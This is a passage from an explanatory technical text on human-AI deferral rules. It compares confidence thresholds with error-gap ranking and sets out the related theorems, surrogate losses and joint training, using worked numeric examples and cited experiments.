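The theorem states that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if C2 holds. Raising the threshold from *a* to *b* removes the cases between the two levels, which lowers average accuracy only if the model was more accurate on those cases than on the ones that remain. C1 implies C2, so it is sufficient, but it is not necessary. Doku describes the conditions as straightforward and considers his main contribution to be explaining why they hold in some settings and fail in others.

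C2 is a weak condition for choosing which cases to defer, because a confidence rule can pass Doku's test and still choose the wrong ones. For example, a model might be right on 50%, 40% and 90% of cases in three equally large groups with low, medium and high confidence. C2 holds, because accuracy on the kept cases rises from 60% to 65% to 90% as the threshold goes up. But if the system can defer only one group, the confidence rule will defer the low-confidence one, leaving cases with 65% accuracy. Deferring the medium-confidence group would have left 70%.

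The theorem also takes no account of how well people do on the deferred cases.

Doku's clearest tests used MovieLens, a collection of 100,000 film ratings. The model predicted ratings, and the system left out the predictions with the lowest confidence. In the main tests, confidence was the number of earlier ratings by the user, the number for the film, or the smaller of the two. The test data contained either new users, new films or ratings from a later period. For the later period, Doku also tried an ensemble of five models and measured confidence by how closely they agreed. The table gives the typical prediction error (root mean square error) on the remaining ratings.

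| Share left out | New users | New films | Later period, counts | Later period, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.068 | 1.027 | 1.024 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.063 | 1.021 | 1.008 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.063 | 1.028 | 1.003 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.062 | 1.035 | 1.001 |

For new users and new films, leaving out more predictions reduced the error, although the gain for new films was tiny. In the later period, using counts to choose which predictions to leave out helped only up to 10%, after which the error rose above its starting point. Doku explains this by distinguishing structural uncertainty, where the model has too little data, from contextual uncertainty, where circumstances have changed. A large count shows that the model has plenty of data about a film, but not that people's tastes have stayed the same.

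Updating the thresholds on recent ratings did not help. Across four consecutive blocks of ratings, the error rose at 14 steps with updated thresholds and at 11 with the original ones. New thresholds can't correct a ranking that has become inaccurate. Scores based on how recent the ratings were did better than counts, and the ensemble did best, though its error rose slightly at one step.

Gating also worked when a model assigned 10,000 hospital records to 12 care pathways, which an algorithm had derived from the data. Accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest confidence band to 94% in the highest. But only 3% of the records met the confidence threshold of 0.8, so people would have had to handle the other 97%.

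Doku recommends checking both conditions on held-out data before using a confidence threshold. For C1 he suggests the rank correlation between confidence and accuracy, but this was a poor guide in his own film tests. The correlation was higher for the later period, where the threshold failed (0.043), than for new films, where the threshold worked (0.015). Plotting accuracy at each threshold is more informative and just as easy with the same data. Doku acknowledges that the evidence for failure under changing circumstances comes mainly from one dataset, and that he ran no live trials. The score that failed in that dataset was a count of ratings, a much cruder signal than most models' own confidence.

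### The case for confidence rules

Confidence rules need no records of human decisions, so a hospital that has only labelled scans can still draw the risk-coverage curve and check for groups in which the model makes confident errors. A rule that compares the model with the radiologists requires records of the radiologists' decisions on enough scans of each kind. If a radiologist's true error rate on one kind of scan is 10%, an estimate from 50 recorded decisions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. That is too imprecise to tell whether the radiologist or a model with an 8% error rate is better at those scans.

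Simple confidence scores are also hard to beat. Rabanser and Papernot included the model's highest class probability in their tests because a large 2023 comparison had found that more elaborate scores often failed to improve on it. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, this score gave an error rate of 10% at 60% coverage, while a more complicated one gave over 20%. These studies only compared ways of measuring the model's uncertainty, so they don't show that confidence beats a rule learned from human decisions.

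Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, give a theoretical argument that supports choosing cases by the model's confidence alone. A rule that compares the person with the model has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases on which each is better. They prove that this calibration becomes harder as the person's expertise grows, and that it can't be fully achieved when the person uses information the system can't observe, such as a conversation with the patient. Estimating the person's accuracy may then add complexity without much benefit. But the model's confidence doesn't reflect that conversation either, so the argument doesn't show that using confidence alone performs better.

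According to Nalisnick and colleagues, the best rule for minimising errors defers a case when the person's chance of being right is higher than the probability of the most likely answer. If the person is equally accurate on every case, this is Chow's rule, and ranking cases by the model's confidence works just as well. But if the person's accuracy varies, ranking by confidence can defer cases that are as hard for the person as for the model.

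## Choosing cases by comparing the model's error with the person's

The error gap of a case is the model's expected error minus the person's. If a model is wrong on 40% of one kind of purchase and an analyst is wrong on 10%, the gap is 0.30, and sending such a purchase to the analyst prevents 0.30 errors on average. A negative gap means the person would do worse than the model.

### Three premises and a ranking

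The argument for ranking cases by error gap rests on three premises:

1. The system's total error is the sum of its errors on individual cases.
2. Either the model or the person decides each case, and the other has no influence on it.
3. The person's expected error on a case is the same whatever else the system defers.

The total expected error is the sum of the errors on each case, and either the model or the person decides each case. Deferring a case therefore replaces the model's expected error with the person's and lowers the total by the gap between the two. The person's error on a case doesn't depend on which other cases are deferred, so the reductions from several deferred cases can be added together.

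Suppose a rule defers a case where the model's probability of error exceeds the person's by 0.05, and keeps one where the gap is 0.20. Swapping them reduces expected errors by 0.15 with no extra human work. Such swaps keep reducing errors until the deferred cases are the ones with the largest gaps. The system should therefore defer the cases with the largest gaps first, and stop when it runs out of reviews or the gap is no longer positive. Filling a fixed quota instead can mean deferring cases that the person handles worse than the model.

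### A worked example with six cases

The cases in this invented example run from the one where the model is least confident to the one where it is most confident.

| Case | Model's expected error | Person's expected error | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.05 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| F | 0.02 | 0.10 | −0.08 |

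The expected number of errors is 1.42 if the model decides every case and 1.22 if the person does. The next table gives the expected total for each number of deferred cases under both rankings.

| Number deferred | By confidence | Expected errors | By error gap | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.42 | none | 1.42 |
| 1 | A | 1.47 | B | 1.12 |
| 2 | A, B | 1.17 | B, D | 0.94 |
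| 3 | A, B, C | 1.22 | B, D, A | 0.99 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | 1.04 | B, D, A, C | 1.04 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | 1.14 | B, D, A, C, F | 1.12 |
| 6 | all | 1.22 | all | 1.22 |

Deferring the two least confident cases gives 1.17 errors, slightly fewer than the person makes alone. A designer who kept the confidence ranking and tuned the number would defer four cases, which gives 1.04 errors. Deferring only B and D, the two cases with positive gaps, gives 0.94 errors with half the human work. The confidence ranking can't match this however many cases it defers, because it defers A and C before D.

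With four deferred cases, both rankings pick the same set, so a trial that compared the two rules only at that deferral rate would find no difference. A designer who tested the confidence rule with a single deferred case would conclude that deferral does harm, because the rule defers case A, where the person can only guess.

### The threshold theorem

Okati and colleagues prove the general result for any fixed model and any cap *b* on the deferral rate. In the notation introduced earlier, the error gap of a case with features *x* is

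$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(m(x),y)\mid x] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(h,y)\mid x]$$

and the expected loss of the whole system becomes

$$L(\pi,m) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(m(x),y)] - \mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,g(x)]$$

The first term is the model's loss when it works alone, which the deferral rule can't change. The best rule therefore maximizes the saving, E[*π(x)g(x)*], while keeping the deferral rate, E[*π(x)*], at or below *b*.

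A Lagrange multiplier turns a problem with a limit into one without. It puts a price *τ*, zero or higher, on each unit of the scarce resource, which here is human review. Charging that price for deferrals, and crediting the reviews that the cap allows, gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)\,g(x)] - \tau\big(\mathbb{E}[\pi(x)] - b\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(x)\,(g(x)-\tau)\big] + \tau b$$

Each case is now a separate decision. Deferring it contributes *g(x)* − *τ*, so deferral pays exactly when the gap exceeds the price. This gives the threshold rule, with *t* for the right price:

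$$\pi^*(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g(x) > t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To find *t*, put the rule back into the expression, which becomes

$$\tau b + \mathbb{E}\big[\max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

For every *τ*, this is an upper bound on the saving of any rule that respects the cap. The best threshold, *t*, is the value of *τ* that minimizes the bound. The bound's slope is *b* minus the share of cases with a gap above *τ*, so the minimum lies where that share equals *b*. If the share of cases with a positive gap is less than *b*, *t* is 0 and some of the available reviews go unused.

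The theorem reduces the choice of cases to estimating *g(x)* and setting one number. Okati and colleagues illustrate the benefit with 72 artificial data points for which they knew the errors. Their model's average loss was 0.0053 alone and 0.0020 when the best rule passed some points to simulated experts. The experts alone would have averaged about 0.0038, judging by the noise that the researchers added to the experts' answers. The model was the same with and without deferral, so the improvement came entirely from dividing the cases between the model and the experts.

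On a real case, nobody knows in advance how much the model's error will differ from the person's, because that depends on the correct answer and on what the person would answer. Okati and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict which new cases the rule would defer.

### Ties at the threshold

As stated, the theorem's rule defers only cases whose gap is strictly above the threshold, which can leave reviews unused when many cases have the same gap. Suppose 30 of 100 purchases have a gap of 0.2, the other 70 have a gap of 0.1, and analysts can review 50. The formula gives a threshold of 0.1, so the rule defers only the first 30 purchases and prevents 6 errors. If the system also defers 20 of the other 70, chosen at random, it prevents 8.

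*A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (Charusaie and Samadi, 2024) builds this random choice into the rule. Charusaie and Samadi warn that the Lagrange method gives the lowest achievable error but doesn't always identify a rule that achieves it. They also prove that finding the best rule under a review budget is NP-hard if the rule can't use chance, so no known method solves every large instance quickly.

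The difficulty arises because a rule that makes no random choices must treat all cases with the same features alike. Suppose there are three types of case, one with 60 cases and an error gap of 0.30, and two with 50 cases each and a gap of 0.25. People can review 100 cases. Deferring the type with the largest gap first uses 60 reviews and prevents 18 errors, but leaves too few reviews to cover either of the other types in full. Deferring both of the smaller types instead prevents 25. A rule that can split a type defers the 60 cases plus 40 from one of the other types, and prevents 28. Most fraud teams or clinics can split a type by picking some of its cases at random, so ranking by error gap still works for them.

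### What one more review is worth

The threshold *t* is also about the number of errors that one more review would prevent, because the next case in line has a gap of about *t*. In the six-case example with one review available, the system defers B. A second review would prevent 0.18 errors, and a third would prevent none, because no case with a positive gap would be left.

Suppose a fraud team's threshold is 0.12 and each wrong decision costs £50. One more review then prevents £6 of losses on average, so adding analyst time saves money if a review costs less than £6. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, a 2026 paper on deciding whom to treat with limited money, also interprets the multiplier as a price per unit of cost.

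In that paper's rule, the benefit of treating someone has to exceed the cost times the price. For deferral, this means a case that takes longer to review needs a larger gap. If one kind of purchase takes 12 minutes to review and has a gap of 0.24, an hour of reviews prevents 1.2 errors. If another kind takes 5 minutes and has a gap of 0.15, an hour prevents 1.8 errors. The team should start with the quicker reviews, although each one prevents fewer errors.

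A designer can also start from a known cost *c* per review and defer every case whose gap exceeds it. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) explains that, under mild conditions, every cap on the deferral rate has a matching cost that leads to the same rule. This *c* covers only the review, because the gap already accounts for the person's mistakes. In the earlier purchase example, a review took £8 of analyst time and a mistake cost £50, so *c* is 8/50, or 0.16. If the analyst is wrong on 4% of purchases, the system should defer when the model's expected error exceeds 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20, the same cut-off that Chow's rule gave.

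*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) states the comparison with an expert as a form of Chow's rule for a fixed model. It notes that removing the expert's loss from the objective leaves the older problem of rejecting cases without modelling who handles them.

When several people could review a decision, the system also has to choose which of them to ask. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that, when reviews cost nothing, the best choice is the expert most likely to be right, provided that expert is more likely to be right than the model. If the model has an 80% chance of being right about a purchase and two analysts have chances of 85% and 92%, the purchase should go to the second analyst. But if that analyst is the best at most purchases, the rule assigns them nearly all the reviews.

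A cap on the average deferral rate doesn't ensure that reviewers can finish each day's work. If they can handle 20 cases a day, and 30 cases exceed the threshold on Monday but only 10 on Tuesday, the average is within their capacity but Monday's workload isn't. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, published in 2024, therefore gives each person a separate limit for each batch of cases, such as a day's work. Ranking each day's cases by how much the model's expected error exceeds the person's, and deferring up to 20 with the largest positive gaps, keeps the work within the daily limit, but it can treat similar cases differently on different days.

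### When confidence gives the same ranking

If the person's expected error is the same on every case, subtracting it from the model's error leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Suppose the person in the six-case example were wrong 20% of the time on every case, close to that person's actual average. The gaps would be 0.25, 0.20, 0.10, 0, −0.15 and −0.18, in the same order as the model's uncertainty. Deferring A, B and C would give the lowest total, 0.87 errors. A designer could rank the cases without the 20% figure, but would need it to decide how many to defer.

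Jitkrittum and colleagues show that confidence works as well as the best rule at every deferral rate if it puts the cases in the same order as the gap between the model's error and the person's. This can happen even when the person's error varies from case to case. For example, if a person makes half as many errors as the model on every kind of case, the gap is half the model's error, so ranking cases by either one gives the same order.

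Their paper concerns cascades, in which a small model passes difficult inputs to a larger one, but the mathematics is the same if a person replaces the larger model. They find that deferring the cases where the first model is least confident is highly competitive with other rules in many ordinary classification tasks. This rule can do badly when the second decider is a specialist, good at one group of cases and poor at the rest, because the first model may be unsure about many cases outside the specialty and defer them to someone who does even worse.

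Choosing cases by the model's confidence also wastes reviews when the recorded answers are partly random. If nobody can predict the recorded answer to a case, the model and the person both perform at chance and their error rates are equal, yet the model's low confidence puts the case near the top of the review queue. Jitkrittum and colleagues found that rules trained to compare the two deciders did better than confidence in tests with specialist models and in tests with noisy labels. Both deciders in those tests were models, so the results don't show how often human error varies enough for such rules to beat confidence.

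Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the loss from a wrong choice about deferral equals the absolute difference between the cost of a review and the gap between the model's error and the person's. If reviews are free, wrongly deferring A adds 0.05 errors and wrongly keeping B adds 0.30.

Rough estimates of the gap can therefore be good enough for ranking cases, but they may be too imprecise for deciding how many to defer. Suppose every estimate in the six-case example could be wrong by up to 0.10. D would still appear to have a gap of at least 0.08, and A and C would appear to have at most 0.05, so with two reviews available, the system would still pick B and D. Without a limit on reviews, it might also defer A, C and F by mistake, which would raise the total from 0.94 to 1.12, worse than the confidence ranking's best result.

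### An early test on photographs of the eye

In 2019, Raghu and colleagues tested the comparison on diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina's blood vessels. Doctors grade a photograph of the back of the eye from 1 (no disease) to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the chance that a patient's grade was 3 or more. They set its cut-off so that it referred as many patients as the doctors did, because otherwise either could look better by referring more people.

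Several doctors had independently graded each test photograph, and a group of doctors had then discussed it and agreed on a final grade. The researchers treated the agreed grade as correct and measured human error as the share of individual grades on the wrong side of the cut-off. The doctors had a lower chance of error than the algorithm on only about 5% of the photographs.

The researchers ranked photographs by a triage score, the person's expected error minus the algorithm's, and gave those with the highest scores to the algorithm. The score is the error gap with its sign reversed, so it divides the cases the same way.

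A real system would have to predict both the model's error and the doctors' error, so the researchers trained two small networks on features that the main network had extracted from the photographs. One learned to predict whether the main network would disagree with the doctors' combined grade, and the other whether two halves of the group of doctors who graded a photograph would disagree with each other. Disagreement among doctors is an imperfect stand-in for human error, because a photograph that every doctor misreads in the same way would count as easy.

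The doctors' error rate was about 5.5%, and the algorithm's was about 4% when it graded every photograph. Dividing the photographs between them lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, so giving the algorithm every photograph was not the best policy, even though it was better than the doctors on average.

Ordering cases by the true error gap produced a much larger gain. The researchers conclude that better predictions of who will err may be worth more than further small improvements in the algorithm's accuracy. But no real system could use the true gap, and this benchmark probably overstates what better predictors could achieve. The researchers calculated human error from the same pool of grades they then sampled to measure performance, so the ordering benefits from chance mistakes that no predictor could foresee from the photograph.

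Ranking by the algorithm's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and full automation, but by less than ranking with the two trained predictors did. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of predicting human error, because the trained predictors also estimated the algorithm's error differently. Ranking by the trained prediction of the algorithm's error alone would separate the two effects.

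### Extra doctors on the remaining photographs

Part of the improvement came from reassigning the doctors' freed time. The researchers kept the total number of doctors' grades fixed and divided them equally among the photographs that the algorithm didn't handle. If the algorithm handled two thirds of the photographs, each remaining one could get three grades instead of one, and the majority decided.

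Second opinions can greatly reduce errors even if the system chooses cases badly. Suppose single doctors err on 5.5% of photographs and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three would err on about 0.9%. If the algorithm then took a random two thirds of the photographs at its 4% error rate, the overall error rate would be about 3.0%, lower than the 3.5% the researchers reported. Real doctors tend to struggle with the same photographs, so voting would help them less. But we can't tell from the 3.5% figure how much of the gain came from choosing the right photographs. To find out, the researchers would need to compare their result with one from choosing photographs at random while sharing grades in the same way.

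The reallocation also makes human error depend on how many photographs the algorithm takes, contrary to the third premise. In their theory, Raghu and colleagues handle this by fixing the algorithm's share first. Each remaining photograph then gets a known amount of human effort, so the ranking by triage score is valid for that share. The designer can repeat the calculation for other shares and pick the best. In the experiment, the prediction of human error didn't change with the number of doctors per photograph.

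### When the algorithm's mistakes count for more

Raghu and colleagues also consider a hospital that regards an algorithm's mistake as worse than a doctor's. They account for this by multiplying the algorithm's error by a factor *λ*. In the six-case example, a factor of 2 makes A and C worth deferring, along with B and D. E and F stay with the model, and F does so until the factor exceeds 5.

Ranking the eye photographs by uncertainty identified a group, 35% of the total, on which the algorithm made no mistakes. The trained predictors raised this share to 44%. The algorithm could have kept those images however large the factor was. On a second set of photographs, with noisier grades, the trained predictors were no better than uncertainty at finding an error-free group, partly because one of the three training runs made two early mistakes. A few photographs can considerably change the size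 of such a group, and zero observed mistakes doesn't mean a zero chance of error.

Okati and colleagues later reported that their method made fewer errors on social-media posts and images of galaxies than a baseline they attribute to Raghu's team. That baseline ranks cases by the model's confidence alone, so the comparison doesn't test the team's two-predictor version. Okati's method also trains the model together with the deferral rule, which may account for some of its advantage.

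### Where the premises can fail

Total error isn't always a sum over cases. An F1 score, like the one in Muric and Minton's threshold sweep, depends on the whole set of answers, so the value of correcting one answer depends on the others. Fairness requirements can have a similar effect. Charusaie and Samadi work out the best rule when the share of "yes" decisions must be similar in two groups. Besides the error gap, the rule must include a term that depends on the group and on how likely the person is to answer "yes". In a test on predicting which criminal defendants would reoffend, the rule produced smaller differences between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, though not necessarily higher accuracy when those differences didn't matter.

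Giving each case to a single decider can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) constructs a situation in which the model has one fact about a case and the expert has another, and no choice between them can be right more than half the time. A model given the expert's fact as an extra input would always be right. Suppose a purchase is honest only if the delivery country matches the customer's home country, which only the analyst can find out, by telephone. If neither country alone helps predict fraud, the model and the analyst each have an error of 0.5 on every purchase, and the gap between their errors is always zero. A rule based on the gap would defer nothing, even though giving the model the result of the analyst's call would settle every case.

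The person's error may depend on what else the system defers, for instance if a long run of hard cases tires people or changes how they judge. Decisions can also restrict each other, as when two patients need the same appointment. Even a simple queue links otherwise unrelated cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a setting where experts can hold only a limited number of waiting cases. The best threshold for deferring a language model's answer then depends on how many cases are already waiting, and when the queue is full, the system has to accept the model's answer. Deferring a case with a small gap in the morning can therefore leave no room for one with a large gap in the afternoon.

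## Training a deferral rule from data

A learned rule estimates the error gap of a new case from records of past ones. Each record contains the features *x*, the right answer *y* and the answer *h* that a person gave. A single record shows only whether the person was right that time, not their expected error. But if an analyst correctly judged 180 of 200 past purchases from new accounts, they will probably judge about 90% of similar ones correctly. A neural network does this averaging without fixed categories because it learns which cases are similar from their features.

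### One loss for the model and the rule

Madras and colleagues, who introduced the name "learning to defer", train the model and the rule together. For each case, their network produces a prediction *m(x)* and a probability of deferral *d(x)*. Training minimises the expected loss of the whole system over the past cases:

$$\sum_i \big[(1-d(x_i))\,\ell(m(x_i),y_i) + d(x_i)\,\ell(h_i,y_i)\big]$$

This is the system loss from Okati and colleagues, with a probability *d(x)* in place of the yes-or-no deferral rule. Training adjusts a network's parameters in small steps, and a small step usually leaves a yes-or-no decision unchanged, which gives no indication of which adjustments would reduce the loss. A probability changes smoothly with the parameters, so it does provide that information. After training, the system defers every case with *d(x)* above 0.5.

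Suppose the model's loss on a past case is 0.7, the person's is 0.1, and the rule defers with probability *d* = 0.4. The system's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.46. Raising *d* to 0.5 lowers it to 0.40, so training raises *d* for this case and others like it. Where the person did worse than the model, training lowers *d*. Over many similar cases, *d* moves towards 1 if the person's average loss is lower and towards 0 if the model's is, so the sign of the error gap determines its direction.

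The formula also affects the model's training. A case with *d* = 0.9 gets only a tenth of its usual weight, so training focuses on the cases the model will probably decide itself.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tried a version of this loss on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, and their network learned never to defer. The model's loss on the training pictures fell towards zero while the expert's stayed constant, so the model looked better than the expert everywhere, although it was not that good on new pictures. One way to prevent this is to train the rule on cases that the model hasn't seen.

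### Deferral as an extra answer

Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more answer that the network can give. If a task has *K* possible answers, the network has *K* + 1 outputs. A standard function called softmax turns the network's raw scores *g* into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$q_k(x) = \frac{e^{g_k(x)}}{\sum_{j} e^{g_j(x)}}$$

The sum runs over the *K* answers and "defer", which has the symbol ⊥. If *q*<sub>⊥</sub> is the largest share, the person decides. Otherwise, the model gives the answer with the largest share. The loss on one past case is

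$$\ell_{CE} = -\log q_y(x) - \mathbf{1}[h=y]\,\log q_\perp(x)$$

where **1**[*h* = *y*] is 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. The first term is the usual loss for learning the right answer. The other term rewards deferral, but only on cases that the person got right.

A loss like this is a surrogate, a smooth stand-in for the number of errors. It is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions, with unlimited data, leads to the same decisions as minimising the errors themselves. To see why this one is consistent, write *η<sub>k</sub>* for the probability that answer *k* is right given the features, and *p* for the probability that the person is right. The average loss on such cases is −Σ *η<sub>k</sub>* log *q<sub>k</sub>* − *p* log *q*<sub>⊥</sub>, and the shares that minimise it are proportional to the weights in front of the logarithms:

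$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k}{1+p}, \qquad q_\perp = \frac{p}{1+p}$$

"Defer" has the largest share when the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer. For example, if a purchase has a 70% chance of being honest and an analyst has a 90% chance of judging it correctly, the best shares are 0.37 for "honest", 0.16 for "fraud" and 0.47 for "defer", so the analyst decides. If the analyst's chance were 60%, the shares would be 0.44, 0.19 and 0.38, and the model would decide.

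The method needs only one network, which helps when data are scarce. Mozannar and Sontag compared it with training one network for the model and another for the expert, then deferring to whichever was more confident. With 2,000 training pictures and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes perfectly, their system classified 70.1% of pictures correctly, against 62.3% for the separate networks.

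They also tested it on CIFAR-10 pictures that crowdworkers had labelled. Simulated annotators who drew their answers from those labels were right 95.2% of the time. The new method reached 96.3% accuracy and the separate networks 95.1%. But the new method deferred 48% of the pictures, compared with 21% for the separate networks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better pictures to defer and how much from deferring more.

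A deferral rule designed only for accuracy can also make the combined system less fair than either the model or the person alone. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much higher the rate of wrongly flagged tweets was for African-American English than for other tweets. The difference was 0.23 for the model, 0.03 for a simulated expert, and 0.45 for a system that deferred by comparing the model's confidence with the expert's. Madras and colleagues address this problem by adding a penalty to the joint loss for differences in the whole system's error rates between groups.

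### Estimates above 100%

A designer may want to know how likely the person is to be right, for instance to weigh that against the cost of a review. With Mozannar and Sontag's loss, solving *q*<sub>⊥</sub> = *p*/(1 + *p*) for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{q_\perp}{1-q_\perp}$$

At the theoretical optimum, *q*<sub>⊥</sub> is at most one half, but the softmax doesn't enforce that limit in a real network. If *q*<sub>⊥</sub> is 0.6, the formula gives a 150% chance that the person is right, which is useless as an estimate, although the decision to defer may still be correct.

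Rajeev Verma and Eric Nalisnick found in 2022 that this loss can produce badly calibrated estimates of the expert's accuracy, according to Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Their repair is a one-versus-all loss, which replaces the single choice among *K* + 1 outputs with *K* + 1 separate yes-or-no questions. Each output has its own probability *σ(g)*, a number between 0 and 1 that doesn't depend on the other outputs:

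$$\ell_{OvA} = -\log\sigma(g_y) - \sum_{k\neq y}\log(1-\sigma(g_k)) - \mathbf{1}[h=y]\log\sigma(g_\perp) - \mathbf{1}[h\neq y]\log(1-\sigma(g_\perp))$$

The last two terms train an ordinary classifier to predict whether the person will be right, so *σ(g*<sub>⊥</sub>*)* estimates *p* directly and can't exceed 1. But the probabilities of the *K* answers no longer have to add up to 1, and Narasimhan and colleagues warn that they can be poor estimates when there are many possible answers.

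### When each review has a cost

These losses work when deferral costs nothing beyond the person's mistakes. Narasimhan and colleagues show what happens when the designer adds a fixed cost *c* for each review. In their version of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, every wrong answer then gets a little credit during training, because even a wrong answer saves the cost of a review. For a case that the person always gets wrong, the best share for answer *k* becomes

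$$q_k = \frac{\eta_k + c}{1 + Kc}$$

With 100 possible answers and *c* = 0.1, an answer that is certainly right gets a share of 0.10 instead of 1, and each wrong answer gets 0.009. If two answers have chances of 60% and 40%, their shares are 0.064 and 0.045. A network trained on limited data can easily mix up numbers this close together. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the model's accuracy fell as *c* rose, even on the training pictures. Mozannar and Sontag's original formula avoids the problem only on cases the expert gets right. The one-versus-all loss has a similar fault once it includes a review cost.

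The repair is to leave the cost out of the model's training and bring it in afterwards. Narasimhan and colleagues propose two ways to do this. In threshold correction, a network estimates the probability of each answer and the person's chance of error *ε(x)*. The system then defers when

$$1 - \max_k \hat\eta_k(x) \ge \varepsilon(x) + c$$

The rule compares the expected errors of the AI system and the person, with a review cost *c* added, and a manager can change *c* without retraining anything. To estimate both errors well, the method uses softmax for the system's answers and a one-versus-all output for the person.

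The alternative is to freeze the finished model and train only a deferral score *r(x)*. On each past case, a mistake by the model pushes the score up by an amount that depends on the mistake's cost, while the review cost *c* and any mistake by the person push it down. Suppose each mistake costs 1, *c* is 0.05, and on a certain kind of case the model errs 30% of the time and the person 10%. The upward weight is then 0.30 and the downward weight is 0.15, so the system defers. The training learns only which of the two costs more, without estimating how often either errs.

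Narasimhan and colleagues tested both methods on three collections of photographs. The "experts" were networks trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both methods mostly did better than the joint losses, especially when the system deferred few pictures. A plain confidence threshold did poorly with specialists, as it did in the tests by Jitkrittum and colleagues, though here mainly when the system deferred many pictures. The threshold was competitive when the second network was good at all the classes.

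### Why the best stand-alone model can be the wrong partner

Two-stage methods don't change the model, which was trained to decide every case. Suppose a model must give the same estimate of appointment length for every patient, and three appointments last 10, 10 and 40 minutes. The estimate with the smallest total squared error is 20 minutes, which gives a total of 100 + 100 + 400 = 600. If a receptionist who knows the third patient takes over that case and gets it right, the total falls to 200. But if the model were also retrained on the other two cases, it would estimate 10 minutes and the total would fall to zero, because only the third appointment had raised its estimate to 20.

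Proposition 4 in Okati and colleagues states this in general terms. The gradient ∇<sub>θ</sub>*ℓ* describes how the loss on a case changes as the model's parameters *θ* change. At the best stand-alone model, the gradients average to zero over all cases, because any remaining pull in one direction would mean that a better model exists. In the example, the two short appointments pull the estimate down exactly as hard as the long one pulls it up. Now take the deferral rule that is best for this model. If

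$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(x)\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(m_\theta(x),y)\big] \neq 0$$

then the deferred cases were pulling the model in some direction, and the kept cases must pull it equally hard the other way. Moving the parameters in that direction improves the model on the cases it keeps, so a different model would make a better partner for the person.

The condition fails if the model is flexible enough to be as good as possible on every case separately, because improving it on one case then doesn't make it worse on another. This is also why Mozannar and Sontag find that, when the model can be any function, the best one to combine with a person is the best stand-alone model. Joint training can help only when the model is too simple or has too little data to fit every case.

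Okati and colleagues show how large the effect can be in an experiment with 72 artificial data points. The true curve switches between a gentle S-shape and a steep one, but the model can fit only a single S-shape. The stand-alone model with its best deferral rule had an average loss of 0.0020, and training the model and rule together cut the loss to 0.0009. The new model was very accurate in some regions and very poor in the rest, which its rule assigned to simulated experts. Combining the new model with the old model's deferral rule raised the loss to 0.0031, so a team that trains a pair like this has to replace both parts together.

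The training method sorts past cases by how much worse the model did than the person, sets aside those with the largest gap, up to the cap on deferral, trains the model a little on the rest, and then repeats the process. The system made the fewest errors with the cap at 80% of cases for tweets and 60% for galaxy images.

A consistent loss doesn't guarantee this kind of specialisation. Mozannar and Sontag generated artificial data with two groups of cases. The expert was as accurate as possible on one group, and the model could draw only a single straight boundary. In its standard form, their loss did no better than separate training. It still pushed the model to learn the answer on cases that the expert got right. When they removed that push, accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than with separate training (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1), but their proof of consistency covers only the standard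 form.

### Simple rules that are hard to find

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) ask in *Who Should Predict?* whether an algorithm can reliably find the best pair of model and deferral rule when both are linear. A linear model divides the space of features with one flat boundary, predicting "yes" on one side and "no" on the other. A linear rule likewise uses one flat boundary to separate the cases to defer from the cases to keep.

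Even when some pair of model and deferral rule makes zero errors, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%, unless a widely held conjecture about computation (that NP and RP differ) is false. Suppose the person always answers "no". The system then answers "yes" only if the rule keeps the case and the model says "yes", so the case has to lie on the correct side of two boundaries. Computer scientists had already shown that finding two such boundaries from examples is intractable. Without deferral, finding a single perfect boundary is easy if one exists.

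Slow algorithms can still find the best pair on a modest number of records. Mozannar and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each past case *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the rule defers it and *t<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the model gets it wrong. The program minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(\max(t_i - r_i,\,0) + r_i\,\mathbf{1}[h_i\neq y_i]\Big)$$

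The program counts only the model's mistakes on cases the rule leaves to the model and the person's mistakes on cases it defers. The designer can cap deferrals or require equal error rates in two groups. The program minimises errors on past cases, so it can overfit if there are few of them.

For larger problems, Mozannar and colleagues propose another surrogate loss:

$$\ell_{RS} = -2\log\big(q_y(x) + \mathbf{1}[h=y]\,q_\perp(x)\big)$$

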